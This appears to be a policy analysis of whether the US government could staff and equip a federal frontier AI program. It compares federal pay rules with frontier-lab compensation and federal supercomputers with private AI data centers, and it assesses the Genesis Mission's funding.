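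The Defense Department can also hire up to 2,500 "highly qualified experts" for limited terms without the usual hiring procedures, but their base pay is close to the senior-level maximum. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, can appoint about 140 scientists and engineers in a similar way and pay five of them up to 150% of Level I.

| Route | Highest basic pay in 2026 | Number of positions |
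|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | No fixed limit |
| Senior-level and scientific posts | $209,600 or $228,000 | OPM allocates them |
| Critical-position pay | $253,100, or more if the president approves | 800 across the government |
| DARPA's special authority | About $228,000 for most, $379,650 for five | About 140 |

The critical-position pay statute requires the president's written approval for a salary above Level I but sets no limit on the amount he may approve. In principle, he could offer several hundred researchers a million dollars each without a new pay law. No president appears to have tried anything like this, and Congress would still have to provide the money.

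Pay will probably not rise in January. On August 26, President Trump announced that he would freeze 2027 base and locality pay at 2026 levels for General Schedule employees, according to OPM's *2027 Special Rates for Certain Law Enforcement Personnel*. He claimed this would not hurt recruitment, according to Government Executive's *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers* (2026). Unions and professional associations disagreed because several agencies were already struggling after the 2025 job cuts, Government Executive (2026) reported a few days later. The alternative was an automatic increase averaging 20.6% in locality pay and 3.1% in base pay, according to MeriTalk, though presidents routinely prevent the full increase.

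The freeze makes little difference to the best-paid researchers. An employee already at $197,200 would gain nothing from higher locality pay unless the Executive Schedule also rose. According to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, that schedule rose by 1% in January 2026, or about $2,000 at Level IV. The freeze matters more for the security officers, contract managers and junior engineers a program would also need.

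Elsewhere in the government, Congress has allowed much higher pay. Doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs can earn up to $400,000, the president's salary. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, has paid its chief executive around $10 million a year, because Congress exempted it from the ordinary pay laws. That pay has been unpopular. In 2020, when it was about $8 million, President Trump said a new chief executive should get no more than $500,000. A law that let an agency pay AI researchers millions would face the same complaint, but Congress has no constitutional or practical barrier to passing one.

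### What frontier developers pay

The best recent figures on personnel spending come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026 and had about 5,300 employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is $322,000 per person for the quarter, or about $1.3 million a year.

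About $1.1 billion of the quarterly cost was stock. The rest, which includes salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to roughly $460,000 per person a year. Even without stock, an average employee may cost Anthropic more than twice the General Schedule cap. These are averages over all staff, including salespeople and lawyers, so they probably understate what the company pays researchers. They also measure accounting cost, and the shares could end up worth far more or less.

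OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that the company expected its total stock compensation to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. OpenAI also advertised a salary of $555,000, more than twice a cabinet secretary's, plus equity for a job leading its work on catastrophic risks.

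OpenAI's British subsidiary paid even more in 2025. It had an average of 110 employees and staff costs of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). That is about $3.1 million at this autumn's exchange rate. Of the total, £87 million was wages and £168 million was share awards, according to *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (Eastmoney, 2026), so even without shares the average was nearly £800,000. The subsidiary's overall average may be closer to a researcher's pay than Anthropic's average is, but the office is too small to represent the whole company reliably.

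The most famous offers were much larger. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered some senior researchers at rival developers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1 billion. His campaign attracted more than 20 OpenAI employees, about half a percent of its staff, and some of them may have received smaller offers. A $200 million package spread over four years would cost as much each year as 39 average Anthropic employees. Offers like these are a poor basis for estimating the payroll of a whole laboratory, because they show what a company will pay for a few people it considers exceptional.

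### How many people a program would need

Developers don't publish how many of their employees do frontier research, so any estimate has to start from total headcounts. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4, and 770 later that year, according to The Information. Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 over roughly the same period. In 2023, then, a company could build a leading model with a few hundred employees, including those who worked on products, finance and hiring.

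Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Many of the new employees must be selling and supporting products, work a federal laboratory could do without. If a fifth to two-fifths of Anthropic's staff work on research and the engineering behind it, that is roughly 1,100 to 2,100 people. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred could plausibly make the main technical decisions, but it is probably too small to also handle the data, experiments, computing clusters and safety tests.

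A thousand researchers is therefore a reasonable size for a small but serious program, and tiny compared with the federal workforce. But the program would need people with experience that only a few companies can provide. In November 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company had deliberately slowed its hiring because "talent density beats talent mass", as quoted by Contrary Research. An agency could fill a thousand positions with good software engineers and still lack the people who know why a large training run fails.

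### What 1,000 researchers would cost

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate, it would spend $17.9 billion a year. The table compares this with the annual cost of 1,000 researchers at several levels of pay. The last row assumes the program has to offer far more than the averages above.

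| Annual cost per researcher | Cost of 1,000 | Share of Anthropic's compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| $197,200 (General Schedule cap, salary only) | $0.2 billion | 1% |
| $1.3 million (Anthropic's average) | $1.3 billion | 7% |
| $3.1 million (OpenAI's British average) | $3.1 billion | 17% |
| $5 million (assumed) | $5.0 billion | 28% |

Some of Anthropic's computing serves customers, but Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the half-year computing bill went to training, research and internal use. Hiring 1,000 researchers would cost 11% of that amount at Anthropic's average and 26% at OpenAI's British average. Ten star researchers at $100 million a year each would add $1 billion. These sums are small compared with the $50–85 billion that one leading developer might spend on construction in a year.

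But annual pay understates what it would take to make people leave. At the end of June, the shares covered by Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than employees would have to pay for them. Options accounting for $50.1 billion of that had already vested, meaning that employees had earned the right to use them. The other $48.1 billion depends on conditions such as staying at the company. Divided evenly among 5,300 people, that is about $9 million each, although early employees surely hold much more than recent ones.

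Replacing $9 million for each of 1,000 researchers would cost $9 billion, about half of Anthropic's annual compute bill. Congress could spread this one-time expense over several years to encourage people to stay. But the government has to pay cash, while a rival company can offer shares that may rise enormously in value. Some researchers would prefer cash because it is safer, but not those who expect their employer to be worth trillions.

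If Congress could pay for the computers, it could also pay for the researchers, even at very generous rates, so money is not the main obstacle. Current practice and pay rules prevent an agency from making competitive offers on a large scale, which supports the weak reading of premise 4. The strong reading would require another reason why researchers would refuse to join or the government could not employ them.

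### Hiring through universities and companies

The Manhattan Project, a common precedent for a federal AI project, largely avoided the civil service. The University of California managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, and the University of Chicago ran the laboratory that built the first nuclear reactor. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. At the project's peak in 1944, about 125,000 people worked on it, most of them building or operating plants.

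The Army originally planned to make the Los Alamos scientists military officers, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was willing. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that military discipline would harm the research, so the laboratory remained civilian. The Army still assigned drafted soldiers with technical training to work there at military pay. A modern program could not draft skilled workers outside a major war.

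Apollo relied on companies even more. Of the roughly 411,000 people working on NASA's programs in 1965, about 34,000 were civil servants and the rest worked for contractors and universities. North American Aviation built the spacecraft that carried astronauts to lunar orbit, Grumman built the lander, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance computer. NASA's engineers still had to set requirements and catch contractors' mistakes. A contractor-run AI project would need far fewer federal researchers than a government laboratory, but it would need some who could judge the contractors' work.

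A federal program could still hire through contractors. Universities and companies operate 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories and employ their staff outside the General Schedule. But for contracts that reimburse a company's costs, federal law caps the compensation the government will cover per employee, at about $670,000 in 2025. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need, and a contractor can pay more out of its own funds.

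A thousand researchers paid at that cap would cost about $700 million a year. Each would receive over three times the General Schedule maximum but about half of Anthropic's average. National laboratories rarely pay near the cap. Their staff scientists usually earn less than $300,000, partly because the Energy Department reviews pay and expects it to be similar to pay at comparable research institutions. A fixed-price contract with a commercial company avoids the cap, because the government buys a result and the company decides what to pay its staff.

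The main weakness of the historical comparison is that DuPont and Grumman had no bomb or Moon program of their own competing with the government's. The companies best able to staff a federal AI project already have competing projects, and might assign their best people to those. A contract could name the researchers who must work on the federal model, but it would be hard to make them care about it more than about their company's own. Using contractors can solve the pay problem, but it doesn't give the government first claim on the best researchers.

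### Security, citizenship and willingness to serve

A secret program would exclude some researchers no matter how much it paid. Applicants for a security clearance generally have to be US citizens. Agencies can give a non-citizen limited access to specific classified information, but they rarely do, and never at the top secret level. Most ordinary civil-service jobs also require citizenship.

These rules matter a great deal in AI. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked where AI researchers studied and worked, found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of the foreign graduates have since become citizens, so the figures overstate how many people the rules would exclude. But citizens with close relatives in China may still wait longer for a clearance or fail to get one.

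In early 2025, most top secret clearances took around eight months to process. An agency can sometimes grant temporary access sooner, and it can begin investigations during construction, so clearances need not delay the first training run by eight months. But the wait would make it harder to replace people who leave, whereas a private developer can hire a replacement in weeks.

The Manhattan Project was more flexible about citizenship. Enrico Fermi led the team that achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, but did not become a US citizen until 1944. Scientists from Britain joined Los Alamos, and one of them, the German-born Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A modern program could likewise accept more risk of espionage to get better people.

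Secrecy also limits what researchers can publish, and publications help them build a reputation and find their next job. This was once a clear reason to prefer industry, but it is a weaker one now that frontier developers keep their most valuable methods secret. An unclassified program could let its staff publish more than those developers allow, though publishing its best methods would help competitors catch up.

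Conflicts of interest are another difficulty. Federal law generally bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and a researcher with millions of dollars in Anthropic shares has a financial stake in whether a federal rival succeeds. Selling the shares would solve this, but the company's planned restrictions let eligible employees transfer only 10% on the first day of trading and another 35% after it reports its 2026 results. An agency can grant waivers, but this would somewhat reduce public trust. Researchers' wealth could also help recruitment, because people who have already made their fortune can afford to take a government salary for a few years.

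Some AI researchers would refuse on principle to work for a federal program. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. A program described as a race against China might provoke similar opposition, while one focused on medicine or safety might attract people who dislike working for a company. Nobody can measure these effects in advance, and attitudes could change quickly in a crisis, as they did among physicists who feared a German bomb.

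### The US Tech Force

The government's largest current effort to recruit software engineers is the US Tech Force, which the administration announced in December 2025. It aims to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms modernizing federal computer systems. Jacobs's *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech* reports that they earn $150,000 to $200,000. More than 10,000 people applied early on.

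Getting applicants into jobs took much longer. By April, OPM had sent agencies a pool of just over 700 approved candidates, but its director, Scott Kupor, wasn't certain that anyone had started work (FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*). In May the program said it had made about 200 hires, of whom around 10 had started (FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*). By mid-November it had about 500 engineers, half of the original goal (FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026)), though Kupor said the program was "going really well".

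Hiring five hundred people in eleven months is slow for a program with strong political support and thousands of applicants. Those hires would replace only about 3% of the more than 16,500 information technology workers the government lost between Trump's return to office and June. In August OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans and to make early-career workers at least 33% of external hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). The early-career goal makes sense for an aging workforce, but it won't bring in many experienced AI researchers.

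The Tech Force has not tried to hire frontier researchers, so it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a federal offer. It does show that capable engineers will apply for jobs that pay much less than private developers do, and that agencies can take months to hire candidates they have already approved. A frontier program would need its own hiring office or a contractor to avoid that delay.

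The program also plans to borrow about 100 experienced managers from technology companies, who would take unpaid leave. Kupor said officials were writing ethics rules so that the managers would not lose their stock options. A frontier program could borrow researchers in the same way and avoid buying out their equity. But the researchers would expect to return to their employers, which might be the frontier program's main competitors, and would take what they had learned with them.

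### Hiring people to test frontier models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within NIST that tests advanced AI systems, competes more directly with frontier developers for staff. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, $10 million would pay for fewer than eight people.

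CAISI's vacancy notice for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* cites a "severe shortage of candidates" to justify a faster hiring procedure. The job involves running machine-learning experiments and developing new ways to evaluate AI, but applicants must first document experience in general skills such as customer service and attention to detail. They are also subject to financial disclosure and drug testing. These conditions would not stop a determined applicant, but a private developer may make an offer before the paperwork is finished.

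Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsored a bill to make the center permanent, thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million a year, but his bill provided $20 million. Both parties supported giving it more resources, so the small budget is a choice that Congress could reverse fairly cheaply.

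The center's trouble keeping a director has been harder to fix with money. In April, Collin Burns had to leave within days of his appointment. The White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. An official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), so his departure is weaker evidence of turmoil. By November the center still had no permanent director, other staff had left, and it had stopped publishing its research.

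Burns's removal is a serious warning for a larger program. Almost anyone qualified to lead frontier research will have worked for a frontier developer. If an administration excludes people because it dislikes their former employer, it loses a large share of the candidates, and the rest learn that their jobs depend on how it views their former employers. A future administration could behave differently, but a researcher considering a four-year project has to think about both the current president and the next.

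Britain's AI Security Institute is a more encouraging example. It recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist, and has hired other researchers from leading developers, though it pays much less than they do. A government can evidently attract some very good people with interesting work and a clear mission. But the institute tests models and studies their risks, and people willing to accept lower pay for that work may not want to build a rival to their old employer's model.

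### Could AI do the researchers' work?

Hiring would matter less if AI systems could do most of the research. Anthropic reported in September that Claude, its AI model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If that share kept rising at the same rate, a program starting two years from now might need a very different staff from the one estimated above.

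Anthropic got this figure by using its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and humans supervised the work that Claude did lead. The company was also preparing to sell shares to investors, who might pay more for a lab that can automate its own work. An outside team with access to the same projects could reach a lower or higher number.

The prospectus contains other signs of automation. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* treats these figures partly as a sales pitch, which seems fair, since the company chose to highlight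 them to investors.

In April, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, was worth more than its monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock. Since Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, the computing for this use may have cost only about a seventh of that value. A federal program that paid list prices would pay much more for the same use.

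Anthropic, the leading example of automated research, is still hiring quickly. Its staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while Claude was taking over most of the coding. AI may have made each additional employee more valuable, or the company may have mostly hired people for sales and support.

Suppose that supervising AI took no time. If AI could lead 26% of a federal program's research, the program would need 740 researchers instead of 1,000 and would save $0.3–0.8 billion a year at the averages above, which hardly changes the argument. If AI could lead 90%, the program would need only 100. Those researchers would choose research directions and catch the AI's subtle mistakes, and companies would probably pay the most to keep such people. The program could easily afford 100 very expensive people, but losing ten of them would hurt it far more than losing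 ten of 1,000.

A federal program would also need the best AI models to do the other 90%. Developers can use new models internally before releasing them, and they restrict what customers may do with the released ones. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include other AI developers training on Claude's answers. The program would need permission to build a competitor with such a model, or it would have to start with weaker models of its own.

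thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, describes "closing the loop", or using each model to help build the next, as Anthropic's core business plan. If the plan works, the company with the best model and the most computing power will improve fastest, and a newcomer will find it harder to catch up by hiring. Automation would then make the shortage of federal researchers less important, but access to frontier models and computers would matter more.

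## Computing power at the national laboratories

Premise 5 is that the federal government cannot provide the computers. On a measure better suited to AI training than the standard supercomputer ranking, the Energy Department's machines are small next to the largest private clusters. The department owns three of the four fastest machines on the standard ranking, but that ranking measures a kind of arithmetic that AI training hardly uses.

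### What the supercomputers are for

The Department of Energy uses its supercomputers mainly for simulation. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, serves the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so weapons scientists rely heavily on simulations to check that old warheads would still work. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, serve unclassified research in fields such as fusion, climate and materials.

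Most of these simulations need 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. A program that models an explosion calculates the state of the material at one instant, uses the result to calculate the next, and repeats this many thousands of times, so rounding errors can grow until they spoil the answer. AI training tolerates much more rounding because each adjustment to a model's parameters is only a rough estimate from a sample of the data. Developers therefore do most of the work with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips handle much faster. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second and almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones.

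The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations at 64-bit precision. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, a Chinese machine, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. But it came fourth on a companion test that mixes high and low precision, because it has no chips that specialize in low-precision arithmetic, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier held the top three places on the mixed test in November 2025, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025).

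The list also leaves out machines whose owners don't submit a result. Neither of the two largest private AI sites appears in its top ten.

### Converting one machine to H100-equivalents

Oak Ridge opened a new machine, Lux, to scientists on November 16, 2026. Lux shows how misleading the TOP500 ranking can be. It entered the list in 14th place, at about a sixth of Frontier's speed, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026).

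1. Lux has a peak 64-bit speed of 317 petaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), and AMD rates each of its MI355X chips at 0.0786 petaflops. Dividing one by the other gives about 4,030 chips.
2. At 8-bit precision, the whole machine peaks at 20 exaflops, or 20,000 petaflops.
3. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 petaflops at the same precision, so Lux is worth 20,000 ÷ 1.98, or about 10,100 H100s.

Frontier has more than nine times as many chips as Lux, but they are older. Its 16-bit peak is about 14.5 exaflops, compared with roughly 10 for Lux. Frontier's chips run no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so Lux is ahead at 8 bits. H100-equivalents are only a rough measure, since they ignore memory, networking and software quality.

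Vendors' figures, by contrast, can overstate computing power. Nvidia quoted 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for two planned machines at Argonne with 110,000 chips between them. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warned readers not to compare that number with the TOP500's. It equals 20 petaflops per chip, which matches Nvidia's figure for 4-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips zeros. At ordinary 8-bit precision, each chip delivers about a quarter of that, equivalent to 2.3 to 2.5 H100s.

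### What is running and what is planned

Four large machines were in service in early December 2026. The power figures for the first three come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), and the H100-equivalents are estimates based on the chips' peak 16-bit performance.

| System | Laboratory | AI chips | Power | H100-equivalents | First ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
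| El Capitan | Livermore | about 44,500 AMD MI300A | 29.7 MW | about 44,000 | 2024 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | about 38,000 AMD MI250X | 24.6 MW | about 15,000 | 2022 |
| Aurora | Argonne | 63,744 Intel Max | 38.7 MW | 32,000–54,000 | 2023 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | about 4,030 AMD MI355X | about 6 MW for the chips alone | about 10,000 | 2026 |

Aurora's range is wide because its official 64-bit peak implies that the chips run at about 60% of Intel's rated speed. The low end assumes the same slowdown for AI work.

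The federal government paid for and owns El Capitan and Frontier, which cost about $600 million each, and Aurora, which cost about $500 million. AMD supplied part of the funding for Lux. In return, it gets about half of the machine's 3.5 million annual node-hours (a node-hour is one server running for an hour), according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). The rest goes to the Genesis Mission.

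The planned machines are harder to pin down.

| System | Laboratory | AI chips | Who builds and pays | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle and the department; terms undisclosed | First half of 2026, missed |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Same partnership; terms undisclosed | None announced |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Nvidia Rubin, number undisclosed | Dell builds, the department pays | Late 2026 |
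| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, number undisclosed | HPE and AMD build; part of a $1 billion deal that includes Lux | 2028 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Rubin, number undisclosed | HPE and Nvidia build for the NNSA | 2027 and 2028 |

In October 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* said construction of Equinox would begin immediately. E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* reported delivery in the first half of 2026. But Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still lists both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". That page is undated and may be out of date, but in November Oak Ridge called Lux the first major addition to the department's computers for Genesis, which would be odd if Equinox were already running. There is also no sign that Doudna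 is in service, and the largest new system on the November TOP500 list was South Korean.

The dates for the two Los Alamos machines come from *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026). Mission is for the NNSA's classified weapons work, so its chips would not be available to an AI program, however many it has. Vision is meant for unclassified science and AI research, so a government program could use it more easily.

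### The largest private sites

Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. SpaceX, which has taken over xAI, owns it. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together drew 93 megawatts in their ranking tests, about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, two of the eight buildings were running by March and the other six were due by the middle of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026).

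The difference in computing power is larger, because the private sites have newer chips. In November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 and Abilene together at 2,120,369 H100-equivalents, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). The four federal machines total 100,000 to 125,000, so each private site has roughly nine or ten times as much as all four combined. The large sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide total 15.8 million, and the federal machines would add less than 1% to that.

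Still, since late 2024 the federal government has owned enough computing power, in theory, to train a model that would have been near the frontier at the time. If Livermore gave all of El Capitan to one AI training run for 100 days, at 8-bit precision and the 40% utilization that Berg and Ho assumed, the run would complete about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is fifteen times Belfield's figure for GPT-4 and about 60% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The weapons program would have to stop most of its largest simulations during the run, and someone would have to adapt the training software to machines designed for other work.

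Solstice would go further. Its 100,000 chips would be equivalent to 230,000–250,000 H100s and could complete about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, three times the estimate for Grok 4. But the department hasn't committed to a date for Solstice, and private training runs may outgrow it before it is running. Suppose it were running by July 2027, two years after Grok 4's release. If the largest private run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would by then be about eight times the size of anything Solstice could do in 100 days. With growth of 2.5 times a year, it would be twice the size.

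This evidence supports the weak reading of premise 5, that the US government does not have the computers. It gives little support to the strong reading, that the government could not buy them, because three machines that together cost about $1.7 billion are poor evidence of what Congress could buy with $50 billion.

### How the public share fell

Governments and universities once owned most of the machines suited to AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems worldwide from 2019 to 2025, identified from public sources. Each had AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Companies' share of these systems' total performance rose from about 40% to about 80% over the period, and most of the rest belonged to governments and universities.

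Governments may have bought as many computers as before even as their share of computing power fell. The performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, while a laboratory typically plans a new flagship machine years in advance and then keeps it for five years or more. A public system that led one year could be a small part of the total two years later.

The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Companies often don't disclose their clusters, while public laboratories announce theirs and submit them to rankings, so the true private share was probably even higher. The figures are also global, so the public share includes Chinese, European and Japanese machines.

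The TOP500 organizers, quoted in ITPro, give a later estimate that five major US hyperscalers (presumably the usual four plus Oracle) owned about 71% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 80%, which counted all companies. The remaining 29% includes smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms, so governments' share must be small.

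The boom has also made it harder to buy an ordinary supercomputer. Only 27 new systems joined the November 2026 list, the fewest since it began in 1993. The organizers blame shortages of memory and other components, which hyperscalers now buy in enormous quantities. Even a laboratory with money can have to wait behind the hyperscalers unless it is partnered with a supplier or has a priority order.

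### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to address the shortage of federal computing power. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI tools into one system, now called the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific foundation models (models trained on broad scientific data and adaptable to particular problems) and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The order called the effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project.

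It did not come with a comparable budget. In December the department announced $320 million for AI capabilities, including automated laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *Argonne National Lab Partners With Riken, Fujitsu, NVIDIA*. In March 2026 it invited laboratories, universities and companies to compete for another $293 million. Phase I awards would be $500,000 to $750,000, and Phase II awards $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu (2026) in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

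Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the mission, said at an event in April that he had been particularly vocal about the gap in federal AI supercomputing. He praised Congress for "fantastic support" but said that staying ahead of China would take more, and that the country had no time to spare. He was asking for money that his program would receive, but the chip counts support his claim about the gap.

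The largest announcement came on July 22, 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from over 15 agencies. The same day, the department named 278 winning projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026).

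Some accounts conflated the two numbers. Skinner (2026) reported that the 278 awards would share up to $5 billion, which can't be right if the department kept to its terms. Even if every project had won the Phase II maximum of $15 million, the total would be $4.2 billion, and Phase I awards are twenty times smaller. One award did exceed the maximum. A project to speed up the design of nuclear reactors received $60 million over three years, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

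A better estimate starts from the $159 million that The Vanguard USA reports for 12 Phase II projects. If those are among the 278 and the other 266 are Phase I, the total is:

- Phase II: $159 million;
- Phase I: 266 × $500,000 to $750,000 = $133–200 million;
- together: about $290–360 million.

That is close to the $293 million in the original call, and about 6 or 7% of the headline figure.

### How much of the $5 billion is new

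Very little of the money appears to be new. The White House's list of commitments includes research awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. Existing databases and buildings can be useful to researchers, but listing them as commitments doesn't give anyone more to spend. UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), a bulletin from a group that connects universities with companies, put "commitments" in quotation marks, apparently for this reason.

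The cash comes largely from existing science budgets. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told a House committee the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also told the committee that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Some of the money is probably additional to existing budgets. For example, the 2025 reconciliation law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data and develop AI models.

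Federal research funding can be relabeled as AI funding, as the case of Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, shows. Riddle reports in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* that officials told Isaacs in January that the program behind his federal grant was ending. He then wrote a proposal for the AI side of his research and won Genesis funding. His laboratory already used AI, but a good scientist in a field without an obvious use for it could not have regained funding this way.

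For 2027, the president asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. That one-year cut of about $4.8 billion nearly equals the entire multiyear Genesis announcement. Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden White House, welcomed the Genesis awards but pointed out to Liu that decades of NSF grants had helped create modern AI. Congress had not enacted the cut by the end of November and may well refuse. If Congress agreed, the government would be paying to use today's AI in science while cutting the kind of research that might lead to the next AI method.

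### Whether Genesis trains frontier models

None of the projects the White House describes is a general-purpose frontier model. They include models of childhood cancers, digital copies of the power grid, and AI tools for designing weapons components. Several projects will train their own models, but on specialized data and at a scale that suits grants of a few hundred thousand or a few million dollars. At its first-half rate, Anthropic would spend $15 million on computing in less than eight hours.

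The Genesis Mission depends on private companies for general-purpose AI. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from its partners, including computing credits and "access to foundational AI models". Developers later extended this arrangement by pledging $2.4 billion in computing power. By the definitions used here, Genesis is a partnership in which the firms keep control of frontier development. It never set out to lead that development, so it should not be judged a failure for not doing so. It could make American science more productive even if the federal government never trains a leading model.

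### Faster machines or a government of tenants

Officials defend vendor partnerships mainly on the grounds of speed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May that Genesis was producing faster and more flexible partnerships with industry, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* (2026). When Argonne announced Solstice and Equinox, it promised researchers immediate access to AI computing through Oracle's existing cloud while the new machines were being built (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*).

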